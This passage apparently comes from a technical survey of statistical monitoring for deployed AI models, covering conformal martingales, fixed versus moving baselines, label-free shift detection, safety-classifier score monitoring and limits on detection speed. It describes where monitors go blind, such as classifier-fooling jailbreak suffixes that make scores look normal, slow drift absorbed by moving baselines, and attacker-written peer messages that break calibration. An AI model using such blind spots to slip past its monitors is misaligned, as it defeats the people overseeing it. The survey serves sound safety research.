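The weighted martingale tests the joint assumption that the inputs have shifted as the weights describe and that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. Its weights start out equal, as in an ordinary martingale. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. When it crosses a preset level, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, derives the weights from that classifier, and updates them as cases arrive. From then on, WATCH adds no new cases to the calibration data.

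Comparing the two martingales gives a diagnosis:

| Martingale on inputs alone | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | Stays low | Mild input shift, which the weights can follow |
| Grows | Raises the alarm | Input shift too severe for the weights to follow |
| Stays low | Raises the alarm | Changed relation between inputs and correct answers |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on data from a survey of medical spending, with a mild input shift after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. After the shift, standard prediction intervals contained the true value more often than the 90% target, so the shift had made them safer. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one, averaged over 200 runs, did not. Its prediction intervals also became narrower, and so more informative, while still meeting the target.

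In an experiment on small photographs with altered brightness, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest alteration, when more than half the test images were still clean. The weighted martingale reacted to a moderate alteration without reaching the alarm level, and raised the alarm only at the most severe one. An operator would want this behaviour, although the results are averaged over only five runs.

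The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, even if someone could estimate density ratios for prompts. It can diagnose a changed relation between inputs and answers only while the input martingale stays low. On a service whose inputs keep changing, that martingale would be high nearly all the time. An alarm from the weighted martingale would then be read as a severe input shift, even if the model had actually begun to answer old questions badly. The alarm would look the same if both the inputs and their relation to the answers had changed.

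### The order of past events

The first four versions of the WATCH paper included a theorem that weighted p-values are independent of one another under any null hypothesis for which the weights are exactly right. This was too general. While preparing the fifth version, Prinster and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, which led them to the gap. They added a condition called bag sufficiency, where the "bag" is the unordered collection of past observations. It requires that, given the bag, the order of those observations provides no further information about the next one.

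The counterexample needs only three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third copies the second, and if they agree, the third is another fair coin flip. The histories 0, 1 and 1, 0 form the same bag but lead to different third values, so the condition fails. Each p-value on its own is still uniform between 0 and 1, but a second p-value below one half makes a small third p-value more likely. A gambler who bets on this earns an average profit of 8.3% even though the null hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality does not apply when the gambler's expected profit is positive, so the false-alarm bound fails.

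The correction does not invalidate the WATCH experiments, because observations are independent under their null hypothesis and therefore satisfy the condition. Conversations generally don't satisfy it, because the order of earlier messages and actions affects what comes next. For them, even perfect density ratios would not be enough to restore the false-alarm bound.

The practical algorithm also departs from the corrected theorem. Once WATCH stops adding to its calibration data, its p-values are no longer strictly independent, as with any fixed comparison sample. The theorem directly covers only the first case after the weights come into use. To extend it to later cases, Prinster and colleagues suggest either drawing fresh calibration data for each new case, which would take a lot of data, or assuming a calibration sample so large that its scores match the true distribution exactly. Without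 one of these, an alarm might only mean that the sample was too small. This is a minor concern for a hospital with many thousands of records, but a serious one for a rare type of request.

### Testing the model on the auditor's prompts

An auditor can choose the prompts, so that changes in users' prompts don't affect the test. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a company that keeps fine-tuning a model, or a regulator who wants to know whether a certified model is still the same. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. An automatic scorer rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, so each model has a distribution of scores. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε, a tolerance that the auditor sets.

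The distance depends on a class of small neural networks that turn each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than one half. It is the largest difference between the two models' average outputs that any network in the class can produce. The test is another betting game. Before each new prompt, the auditor trains a network φ on the earlier scores to make that difference as large as possible. If b is the original model's score on the new prompt and b′ the current model's, the money is multiplied by

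(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

When the models are within ε of each other, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, dividing by e^ε ensures that the money cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as it does for a conformal martingale. Unlike exchangeability, this null hypothesis can remain true through small changes.

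Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. With a 5% false-alarm limit and at most 2,000 prompts per test, they detected the change almost 80% of the time even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. Larger changes needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred. When they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, false alarms stayed below 5%.

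Choosing the tolerance, ε, is less straightforward. One experiment used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, about 0.0038. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic of these, trained to turn code into text, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A translation experiment used an ε of about 0.0072, the distance produced by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

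These tolerances express how much variation an auditor considers normal, but they do not limit risk. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to an unsafe answer and 0 to any other. A rise in unsafe answers from 0.1% to 0.4% changes the distance by less than 0.003. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the null hypothesis remains true and the test should not raise an alarm, although unsafe answers have quadrupled. An auditor who cares about rare failures would need a smaller tolerance and many more prompts. Richter and colleagues also say that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never appear on general prompts.

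A tolerance of zero avoids this blind spot in principle, but the test then also flags harmless changes in behaviour. Cheaper tools take this strict approach to detect any change in the model behind a provider's interface. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that looks for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, then repeatedly queries the model with them. In tests on models with small known changes, it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output text. A customer can use such a tool to detect that the provider has swapped the model, but not to determine whether the new one is more dangerous.

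Auditing with fixed prompts can support the claim that the model has changed little on those prompts, which is a useful part of a safety claim. It does not cover changes in what people ask. In the earlier example, people began asking more medical questions and the overall failure rate rose, but an audit would correctly have found no change because the model stayed the same.

### Fixed and growing baselines

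A monitor of live traffic has to compare new data with a baseline. The ordinary conformal martingale adds every case to its comparison pool, so after a shift, the new cases fill the pool and later ones start to look typical. Liu and colleagues call this test-time contamination.

Suppose a pool holds 100 old scores and, after a shift, every new score is higher than all of them. The first new case gets a p-value below 0.01. Once 100 new cases are in the pool, the next p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. After 900 new cases the average is 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected if nothing had changed. The alarm would sound long before then with a shift this extreme, but with a milder one the evidence can fade before the alarm sounds. Kuang and Xia point out that this affects early changes most, because new cases soon make up a large fraction of a small pool.

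*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) avoids contamination by comparing every new score with the same fixed reference set. A finite reference set differs slightly from the old distribution, and a gambler could profit from the error even if nothing changed. The method therefore charges a fee on every bet, in proportion to the possible error. With 1,000 reference cases, one standard formula bounds the error at about 0.05 with 99% confidence, so the average p-value has to move from 0.5 to below 0.45 or above 0.55 before a constant bet can profit. With 100,000 cases, the bound is about 0.005.

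More reference data therefore make a fixed baseline more sensitive to every change, including harmless ones. This helps when the old distribution should persist, as with a camera whose lens should not degrade. But a fixed baseline for a chatbot goes steadily out of date as users find new things to do with the chatbot.

### Five agents that learn from one another

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tests what happens when the baseline moves with the data instead. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, uses the mean and standard deviation of past measurements and sounds an alarm when a new one falls too many standard deviations from the mean. The past measurements can come from a fixed period or from a window that slides forward.

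The simulation had five agents, each a language model (GPT-4o mini) with a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers, and the correct answer to each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent began with a different part of the answers. At each step it picked another agent at random, asked that agent five questions, and could store the replies.

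Agents that never replaced what they already knew soon settled into a fixed state, and their accuracy on the ten questions whose answers changed fell to about 20%, which was chance level. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better on those questions. Their behaviour had to keep shifting because the right answers kept changing. A monitor that flags all change in behaviour would flag these agents for adapting correctly.

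Helm and colleagues monitored the group by putting the same questions to every agent at each step and converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then reduced the group's state to a single reading, so that similar states get similar readings. One chart had fixed limits based on steps 100 to 300. After that, the readings drifted below the old average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although nothing was wrong. On a chart with limits based on the most recent 200 steps, the limits moved with the drift and the readings stayed mostly within them.

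This is direct evidence that a fixed baseline can fail on agents that learn, though it comes from one small simulated system with a simple task. Xie cites the study as a reason to doubt fixed baselines for deployed agents in general. Helm and colleagues also fitted their readings to all time points together, so each reading depended partly on later data, which a live deployment would not have. An operator would instead have to tie the readings to some reference period, and behaviour in that period would then affect all later comparisons.

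### Why a moving baseline absorbs lasting changes

Suppose the readings are independent draws from one distribution, and the whole distribution then shifts up or down by a constant amount and stays there. Helm and colleagues prove that once the sliding window contains only readings from after the shift, the chance of an alarm at each step is exactly what it was before the shift.

Suppose an alarm's limits are three standard deviations above and below the mean of a window containing the last 200 readings. If readings are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the limits are near 7 and 13, and about 0.3% of readings fall outside them. If the average reading then jumps to 12, about 16% of readings exceed 13 at first, so an alarm is likely within a few steps. But the new readings also enter the window and raise its mean. After 200 steps, the window contains only new readings,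 the limits have also risen by 2, to about 9 and 15, and the alarm rate is back to 0.3%.

A lasting change can therefore raise the alarm rate only while the window contains older readings. This suits abrupt changes, but the chart can absorb harmful drift just as it absorbs useful learning. Helm and colleagues explain that charts which add up small deviations over time have the same weakness if their reference comes from recent data, because the absorption comes from the reference. The 0.3% is also a rate per step, so false alarms will keep occurring, about one every 350 steps in this example. Unlike methods based on Ville's inequality, the chart does not bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

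Operators already use moving baselines where they expect sudden changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on 189 commercial model endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model), which the researchers queried every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before and reported a change if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes across seven providers. One provider, when asked, said that it makes changes regularly. Two days after a lasting change, both sets of responses come from the new model and the difference disappears, as the lemma would suggest. This was not a problem for the researchers, because they only wanted the date of the change.

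### A theorem about two charts and a conjecture about all monitors

Helm and colleagues call their main result a learning-security tradeoff. A monitor should not raise more false alarms when agents adapt to a changing world, and it should detect harmful drift. They prove that each of their two charts fails one of these requirements. The chart with a moving baseline can miss harmful drift, while the one with a fixed baseline raises more false alarms once a legitimate change exceeds its limits, because at least half the later readings will then typically fall outside them. Their theorem also states that the fixed chart detects harmful drift, but the proof covers only the two failures.

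Helm and colleagues then conjecture that no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary. But the two charts measure only how far behaviour has moved, and a monitor with other information might do better. In the simulation, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could have checked whether a change in behaviour made the agents more or less accurate. They leave open whether access to an agent's internal activations, reasoning or tool calls would remove the conflict, although they expect that it would not.

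The theory also assumes that a healthy system's readings are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this holds neither in practice nor in their simulations, where healthy agents keep drifting. They say the results extend to readings whose dependence fades over time, though the proof is more involved. The absorption probably still happens without this assumption, because it comes from the way the limits follow the readings. The exact alarm rates, which a safety claim would need, are much less certain to hold.

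A moving baseline is a problem for calibrate-then-monitor even when nobody intends harm, because the safety threshold still comes from the original calibration data. For example, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose by less than two percentage points a month on average in the year to June 2025. A monitor that compared each month with the previous one could have raised no alarm all year, even as the mix of messages moved 20 points away from the mix a developer had used for calibration.

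The developer could recalibrate whenever the baseline moves, but this requires newly graded answers each time. Running a moving baseline and a fixed one together requires less grading. The moving baseline detects sudden changes, and the fixed one measures how far the data have drifted since calibration. Someone then has to decide whether the old threshold is still usable, and the size of the drift alone is not enough to decide that.

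## What the monitored signal can and cannot reveal

To decide whether an old threshold is still usable, an operator needs to know whether the system's answers have become riskier. Graded answers would show this, but correct labels often arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and one to three years in consumer credit. Most monitors therefore track signals that don't need labels, such as an embedding of each prompt or the score a safety classifier gives it. These signals can reveal only some increases in risk.

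### A change that leaves the inputs alone

Suppose a health authority halves the recommended dose of a drug. People keep asking a chatbot the same questions and it keeps giving the same answers, but many of those answers are now dangerous. No monitor that reads only the questions can detect this, because the questions are the same before and after the change.

Let X₁, …, X_t be the inputs so far. The change alters the relation between inputs and correct outcomes, P(Y|X), but leaves the joint distribution of the inputs as it was. The monitor raises an alarm when some statistic T(X₁, …, X_t) crosses a limit. The distribution of T depends only on the distribution of the inputs, so

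P(alarm | change) = P(alarm | no change) ≤ α.

If a shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, a monitor that uses only the inputs is no more likely to raise an alarm than if there had been no shift. If its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, its chance of ever detecting the shift is also at most 1%, however large the shift is and however long the monitor runs. Monitoring the model's answers or confidence does not help if the model is unchanged, because it computes both from the inputs. The same limit applies to a monitor of any summary of the inputs if the shift leaves the distribution of that summary unchanged.

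Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million consumer loans, changing which borrowers defaulted but not the data the model received about them. Four label-free measures, which tracked the borrowers' features and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence, did not change at all in any time window. They had to stay the same because their inputs did, so the result adds no evidence to the proof. The measures did respond when Solozobov altered the borrowers' features. An index of feature drift rose by as much as 1.84, and a common industry rule of thumb treats a value of 0.2 as drift.

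How much this blind spot matters for a language model depends on the loss. A reader can tell from the text alone whether an answer contains a slur or instructions for a weapon. For such losses, the relation between text and label is nearly fixed, so risk rises only if the prompts or the model change. The blind spot affects outcomes that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a dose is still correct or whether code still runs with the latest version of a library. A general-purpose model produces many answers of both kinds.

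### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system could also examine each input separately and treat unfamiliar ones with caution, the ability Dietterich considers necessary for safety in an open world. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *GradPCA* (2025), a paper about one such detector, proves that for any fixed detector and any distribution of familiar inputs, there is a distribution of unfamiliar inputs on which the detector does no better than guessing. A detector divides all possible inputs into those it accepts and those it rejects. If every unfamiliar input is among those it accepts, it misses them all, and on an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs it is right at most half the time.

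This is a worst case, so the useful question is which restrictions on the unfamiliar inputs make detection possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if some training procedure gets as close as one likes to the best achievable error as its sample of familiar data grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove the following:

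- If any pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where the detector has no real choice to make. The obstacle is overlap, since the same input can come from either distribution.
- If the two distributions never overlap, detection is still not learnable when three things hold: the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit), for every input some detector in the class rejects it, and some detector accepts infinitely many inputs.
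- If the distributions never overlap and the detectors are fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

The last result offers very little hope for chatbots, even though the number of prompts of limited length is finite. Without further assumptions, any prompt missing from the sample could be an unfamiliar one, so the sample must include practically every familiar prompt before the detector can accept them all. The sample might therefore have to be as large as the number of possible prompts.

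A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs helps a detector much more than a lack of overlap alone. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough by itself, even if the required sample size is allowed to differ between distributions. But if every unfamiliar input lies further than some known distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results when the distributions do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

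A gap of this kind is plausible between photographs of animals and X-ray images. Safety depends on a gap between dangerous and harmless requests, where it is least plausible because the two can differ by a few words.

These theorems limit filters that classify inputs one at a time. An alarm that monitors a stream of inputs has an easier task. If questions about poisons rise from 1% to 5% of requests, no single request is unfamiliar, but the stream has clearly changed. A shift alarm can therefore detect the change even when the old and new inputs overlap, as long as the monitored summary still contains the feature that changed.

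A monitored signal may lack the information needed to detect a shift. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2025), Yang, Yu and Desell prove that this can happen when a network learns representations without labels. For example, a photograph of a face might have two independent parts, the person's identity and their expression. If a network trains on a task that requires only the identity, and training discards everything the task does not need, the resulting representation contains no information about expressions. No detector built on that representation can recognise a new expression. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

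The theorem assumes exact independence and perfect compression, which real networks are unlikely to have. A weaker version still holds, because a representation with very little information about a label forces a high error rate. Yang and colleagues also explain that the usual benchmarks miss the problem because they take familiar and unfamiliar images from different datasets, which differ in many ways unrelated to the label. When the researchers instead withheld randomly chosen classes from a single dataset, existing label-free methods failed under the conditions that the theory predicts. A chatbot monitor could have the same problem if it used an embedding that captured a request's topic well but its purpose badly.

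### Estimating errors without labels

Some methods try to track harm using only the labels that developers collected before deployment, so each has to replace the missing deployment labels with an assumption. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) says that estimating a model's accuracy before labels arrive is extremely hard and often impossible.

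Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, build on the risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needs true labels, and replace those labels with estimates:

1. A second model learns to estimate, from the input alone, how large the main model's error will be.
2. On labelled calibration data, the developer chooses a cut-off for what counts as a high error and another for the estimated error. The monitor will flag cases above the second cut-off. The developer picks the pair that catches the most high errors while keeping mistaken flags below a limit, such as 20% of all flags.
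3. In deployment, the monitor counts the share of cases that it flags.
4. It subtracts an allowance for mistaken flags and for sampling error. If the result exceeds the rate of high errors in the calibration data by more than a set tolerance, it raises an alarm.

The estimates can be poor as long as they put most cases in roughly the right order. The reasoning behind the fourth step is that

P(high error) ≥ P(flag) − P(flag and low error).

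Suppose 12% of calibration cases had high errors, and the monitor flagged 10% of all cases, including 2% by mistake. If it flags 25% of cases in deployment, at least 23% have high errors, up from 12%, provided that mistaken flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases. The method's main assumption is that mistaken flags, averaged over the deployment so far, are no more common than during calibration. If this holds, Amoukou and colleagues can bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the second model rates a wave of odd but harmless requests as difficult, the assumption fails and the bound no longer holds.

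The assumption limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. The second model receives only inputs, so its estimates would stay the same if the recommended dose changed. In experiments on several thousand artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its detections were false. This is a good result, given that the error estimates explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. Natural shifts were harder to detect. When Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict incomes in one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 2% of its detections were false. The absence of an alarm from such a monitor is therefore weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

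Disagreement between models can also substitute for labels. Several slightly different models usually fit the training data about equally well. They tend to agree on inputs like those in the data and to disagree where the data are sparse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern in a monitor called D3M, for classifiers with a fixed list of answers. D3M's network learns a range of plausible outputs for each input. The developer draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range, measures how often each set disagrees with the network's main predictions on a batch of held-out data, and records the highest rate. Repeating this over many batches shows how much disagreement is normal. In deployment, the monitor computes the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded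 values.

With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected a harmful shift 99% of the time when tissue images came from a different hospital, 74% of the time on a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs, and 69% of the time on heart-disease records. The heart-disease figure had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs. D3M also raised few alarms on several years of newer hospital records on which the model's accuracy had barely changed, which few shift detectors manage. But the 10% false-alarm rate applies to each batch separately, not to the whole period of monitoring.

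The alternative predictions come from one network and one set of training data, so they can all be wrong at once. None of them would reflect the new dose. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, D3M detects harmful shifts and does not flag harmless ones. The proof needs some such assumption, because the dose example would otherwise be a counterexample. A version for chatbots would also need a definition of disagreement between two free-form answers, which can say the same thing in different words.

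Zhou and colleagues do not estimate errors at all. Their monitor bets, like a conformal martingale, but learns from the stream what to bet on. Before each new text arrives, it uses the earlier ones to choose a function f that should give higher values after a change. It then multiplies its money by

1 + λ · (f(new text) − average of f over the calibration texts),

where λ sets the size of the bet. Suppose the monitor suspects that an AI scribe, which writes up medical consultations, has begun to mention a certain drug more often. The drug appears in 10% of calibration notes, f is 1 for a note that mentions it and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A note with the drug multiplies the money by 1.45 and a note without it by 0.95, which averages to exactly 1 if nothing has changed. If the share has risen to 40%, one unit typically grows to 100 in about 40 notes.

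The function can come from a classifier trained on embeddings or from a language model that proposes concepts in plain words. On three real datasets, including one from a deployed AI scribe, monitors that learned their function this way detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level. Learning the function makes it less important to choose the right measure in advance. When an alarm comes with a named concept, a person also has something to investigate.

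The guarantee covers only the average run length, so it allows false alarms. The proof holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 texts were enough in the experiments. The calibration texts must be drawn independently from the distribution before the change, and the monitor may not use them to choose f. The null hypothesis is still that nothing at all has changed, so a monitor that detects changes better will also detect harmless ones sooner.

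### Four safety classifiers

Many deployed chatbots rely on a safety classifier, a model that scores each prompt or answer for how likely it is to be unsafe. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether the scores themselves can reveal a shift. The study covered four classifiers: two small ones based on the DeBERTa language model, and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections:

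- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts that mix languages
- harmful passages placed inside long texts
- publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training
- harmful prompts with a machine-generated ending meant to fool a classifier.

The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from the start of the stream and measured the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Leong counted a run as a success only if the alarm came after the shift and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), and false alarms caused all 106 failures. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Delays varied across pairings of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took about 28 prompts to detect with one of the DeBERTa classifiers and about 86 with ShieldGemma.

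These figures measure how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores. As Leong states, they do not measure how well it detects a loss of accuracy. The early prompts were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would give the later prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. The test software cut each long text off after 1,000 characters, so in two thirds of them the classifier never reached the harmful passage. The monitor still detected the shift, based on the harmless text around it.

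Leong also tested the reverse case, using 22 harmful prompts with machine-generated endings that had caused the main DeBERTa classifier to rate them safe. Their scores looked like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The test was small, with too few prompts to fill even a window of 100. Even with Llama Guard, which rated most of the same prompts unsafe, the monitor raised a valid alarm in only 14 of 40 runs. Still, this failure is expected when a monitor uses only the classifier's scores, because an attack that succeeds against the classifier makes those scores look normal.

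Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also caused false alarms. Leong calibrated the alarm on uniform harmless traffic, then tested the main DeBERTa classifier on a harmless mixture that included general chat, computer code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%, so this can fix the problem wherever such traffic is available and stays representative.

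### When every weight is the same

After an alarm, an operator might try to adjust the calibrated threshold by reweighting the old prompts, using a classifier trained to distinguish them from new ones. Leong found that this step failed without warning for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but the calibration set had only 300 prompts, so the trained classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It scored every old prompt as completely unlike the new ones. Every old prompt therefore got the same minimum weight, which left the threshold practically unchanged.

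The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, was close to its maximum of 300 because no real reweighting had taken place. The figure is misleading here, since a value that high normally means that the data were reweighted with little loss of data.

A control experiment on one of the smaller classifiers suggests that the separation was partly spurious. Leong randomly split a single set of harmless prompts into mock "old" and "new" groups. The classifier memorised its training examples, sorting 94% of them correctly, but did about as well as chance on prompts it had not seen.

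First compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the weights useful again. On the public jailbreaks, the set of possible labels contained the right one in 88.5% of cases for Llama Guard, up from 55.5%, and in 89.5% for ShieldGemma, up from 69%, against a target of 90%. Leong did not test this fix on the other shifts. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so even perfect weights would give no guarantee in this test. The improvement is encouraging but not enough to support a safety claim.

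### The same question with wrong answers from peers

A model's scores can also change while the question stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, so that 90% of the answer sets contained the right answer, a share called coverage. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other AI models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 74%. When the other models disagreed with one another, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

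In one run, the right answer dropped out of the prediction set for 19.8% of the questions and entered it for 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points. Marginal guarantees apply only on average, so they can hide larger failures on some groups of questions. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, overall coverage fell to 76%, but coverage on a group of low-confidence questions fell from 87% to 47%. Combining the models gave little protection because all four had read the same conversation.

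With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Larger size did not prevent the drop in Qwen2.5-32B, where coverage fell to 63%.

Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, meaning a change in how the model scores an answer to a fixed input because something in the context has changed. A monitor that reads only the questions would miss the shift because the questions are identical. Reweighting fails for the same reason, since each question is as common as before and every weight is therefore 1. A monitor of the model's confidence might even show higher confidence after the shift. In Hu and Su's example, which uses made-up numbers, a model gives the right answer a probability of 55% on its own, but gives a wrong answer 70% after reading its peers' messages.

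One can object that this defines the input too narrowly, since the model reads the peers' messages just as it reads the question. On this view, the way the model turns text into scores has not changed. The model was calibrated on questions without messages and then used on questions with messages, which is an ordinary shift in the inputs.

The objection seems to describe the situation correctly, and accepting it has a practical benefit, because a monitor that reads the whole text would immediately detect the shift that the peers' messages introduce. But calibration becomes harder, because each calibration case must now pair a question with a conversation, and these pairs must be sampled as they will occur in use. Reweighting the old cases cannot supply such pairs, because none of the old cases contains a conversation. The same problem arises with everything else a deployed model reads, including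 retrieved documents, tool results and earlier turns. The more of this material the input includes, the fewer calibration cases resemble any new one.

If the peers are other AI agents with stable habits, a developer can record their conversations and calibrate on them. Hu and Su tried this with the wrong-answer conversations. It repaired the guarantee by returning overall coverage to 90%, and coverage on the low-confidence group rose to 84%. However, the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Under a rule that lets the system act alone only when its set contains a single answer, and otherwise passes the question to a person, the system acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without peers.

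Recording the messages does not help for long if an attacker writes them. Hu and Su point out that an attacker can change the messages after seeing how the defender has calibrated, so there is no fixed distribution of conversations to sample. Treating the messages as input shifts the problem from the model's scores to the population of inputs, and calibration still needs a stable source of cases.

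An alarm triggered by the new conversations also would not show whether they do harm. Coverage rises when the peers all agree on the right answer and falls when they all agree on a wrong one, but in both cases the monitor receives a question followed by unanimous messages. Someone who knows the right answers has to grade at least a small sample to tell the two cases apart.

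## How long detection takes when failures are rare

Grading a sample of answers shows directly whether a system has become more dangerous. But when failures are rare, nearly all the graded answers are fine both before and after the failure rate rises. An alarm can detect the rise only after enough failures have been graded, and the system keeps failing at the higher rate until then.

### The limit on detection speed

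In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how quickly any monitor can detect a change. His early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. In Lorden's setting, observations are independent. They follow one known distribution, P₀, up to some unknown moment and another known distribution, P₁, from then on. His result connects three quantities:

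- The average run length, γ, is the expected number of observations before a false alarm if nothing ever changes.
- The detection delay is the expected number of observations between the change and the alarm, for the worst timing of the change and the worst run of data before it.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P₁‖P₀), is the average of ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)) over observations x from the new distribution. It measures how much evidence of the change one new observation provides, and it is zero if the distributions are the same.

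As γ grows, the shortest possible delay approaches

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains this intuitively. To keep false alarms that rare, a monitor must collect ln γ units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each observation after the change adds D units on average.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method reaches this limit. It adds up ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)) over the observations, resets to zero whenever the total turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any permitted false-alarm level, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) explains. Using CUSUM requires knowing both distributions, but operators seldom know the failure rate that a future change will bring, so in practice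 they should expect longer delays.

### A tenfold rise in failures

Suppose a system's failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The monitor gets a correct label for every interaction, and the operator accepts one false alarm per million observations. The divergence is

0.0001 · ln(0.0001/0.00001) + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999/0.99999) ≈ 0.00014.

Each interaction provides so little evidence on average because almost all interactions are successes, which barely help identify the true failure rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that its own signal provides about 3.5 units of evidence per token, about as much as 25,000 interactions provide here. Since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 98,500 labelled observations, during which the system fails about 10 times.

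If people label only a random 1% of interactions, collecting the same number of labels takes about 9.85 million interactions. The system fails about 985 times during those interactions, and people label about 10 of those failures.

These figures are too pessimistic for such a lenient false-alarm setting. The formula is accurate only for large γ, and at the old failure rate a million observations contain ten failures, so the operator is accepting one false alarm for every ten ordinary failures. The operator can do better with a crude rule that raises the alarm whenever two failures occur within 11,800 labelled observations of each other. This rule also gives one false alarm per million observations, but it detects the change after only about 24,400 observations on average, or two to three failures. If 1% of interactions are labelled, that means 2.4 million interactions, including about 240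 failures.

The formula is more reliable for estimating how much a stricter false-alarm setting lengthens the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 16,400 observations to the delay, or one to two failures if every interaction is labelled. Sparse labelling has a much larger effect. If only one interaction in a hundred is labelled, a hundred times as many failures occur before the alarm.

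### What 10,000 clean trials establish

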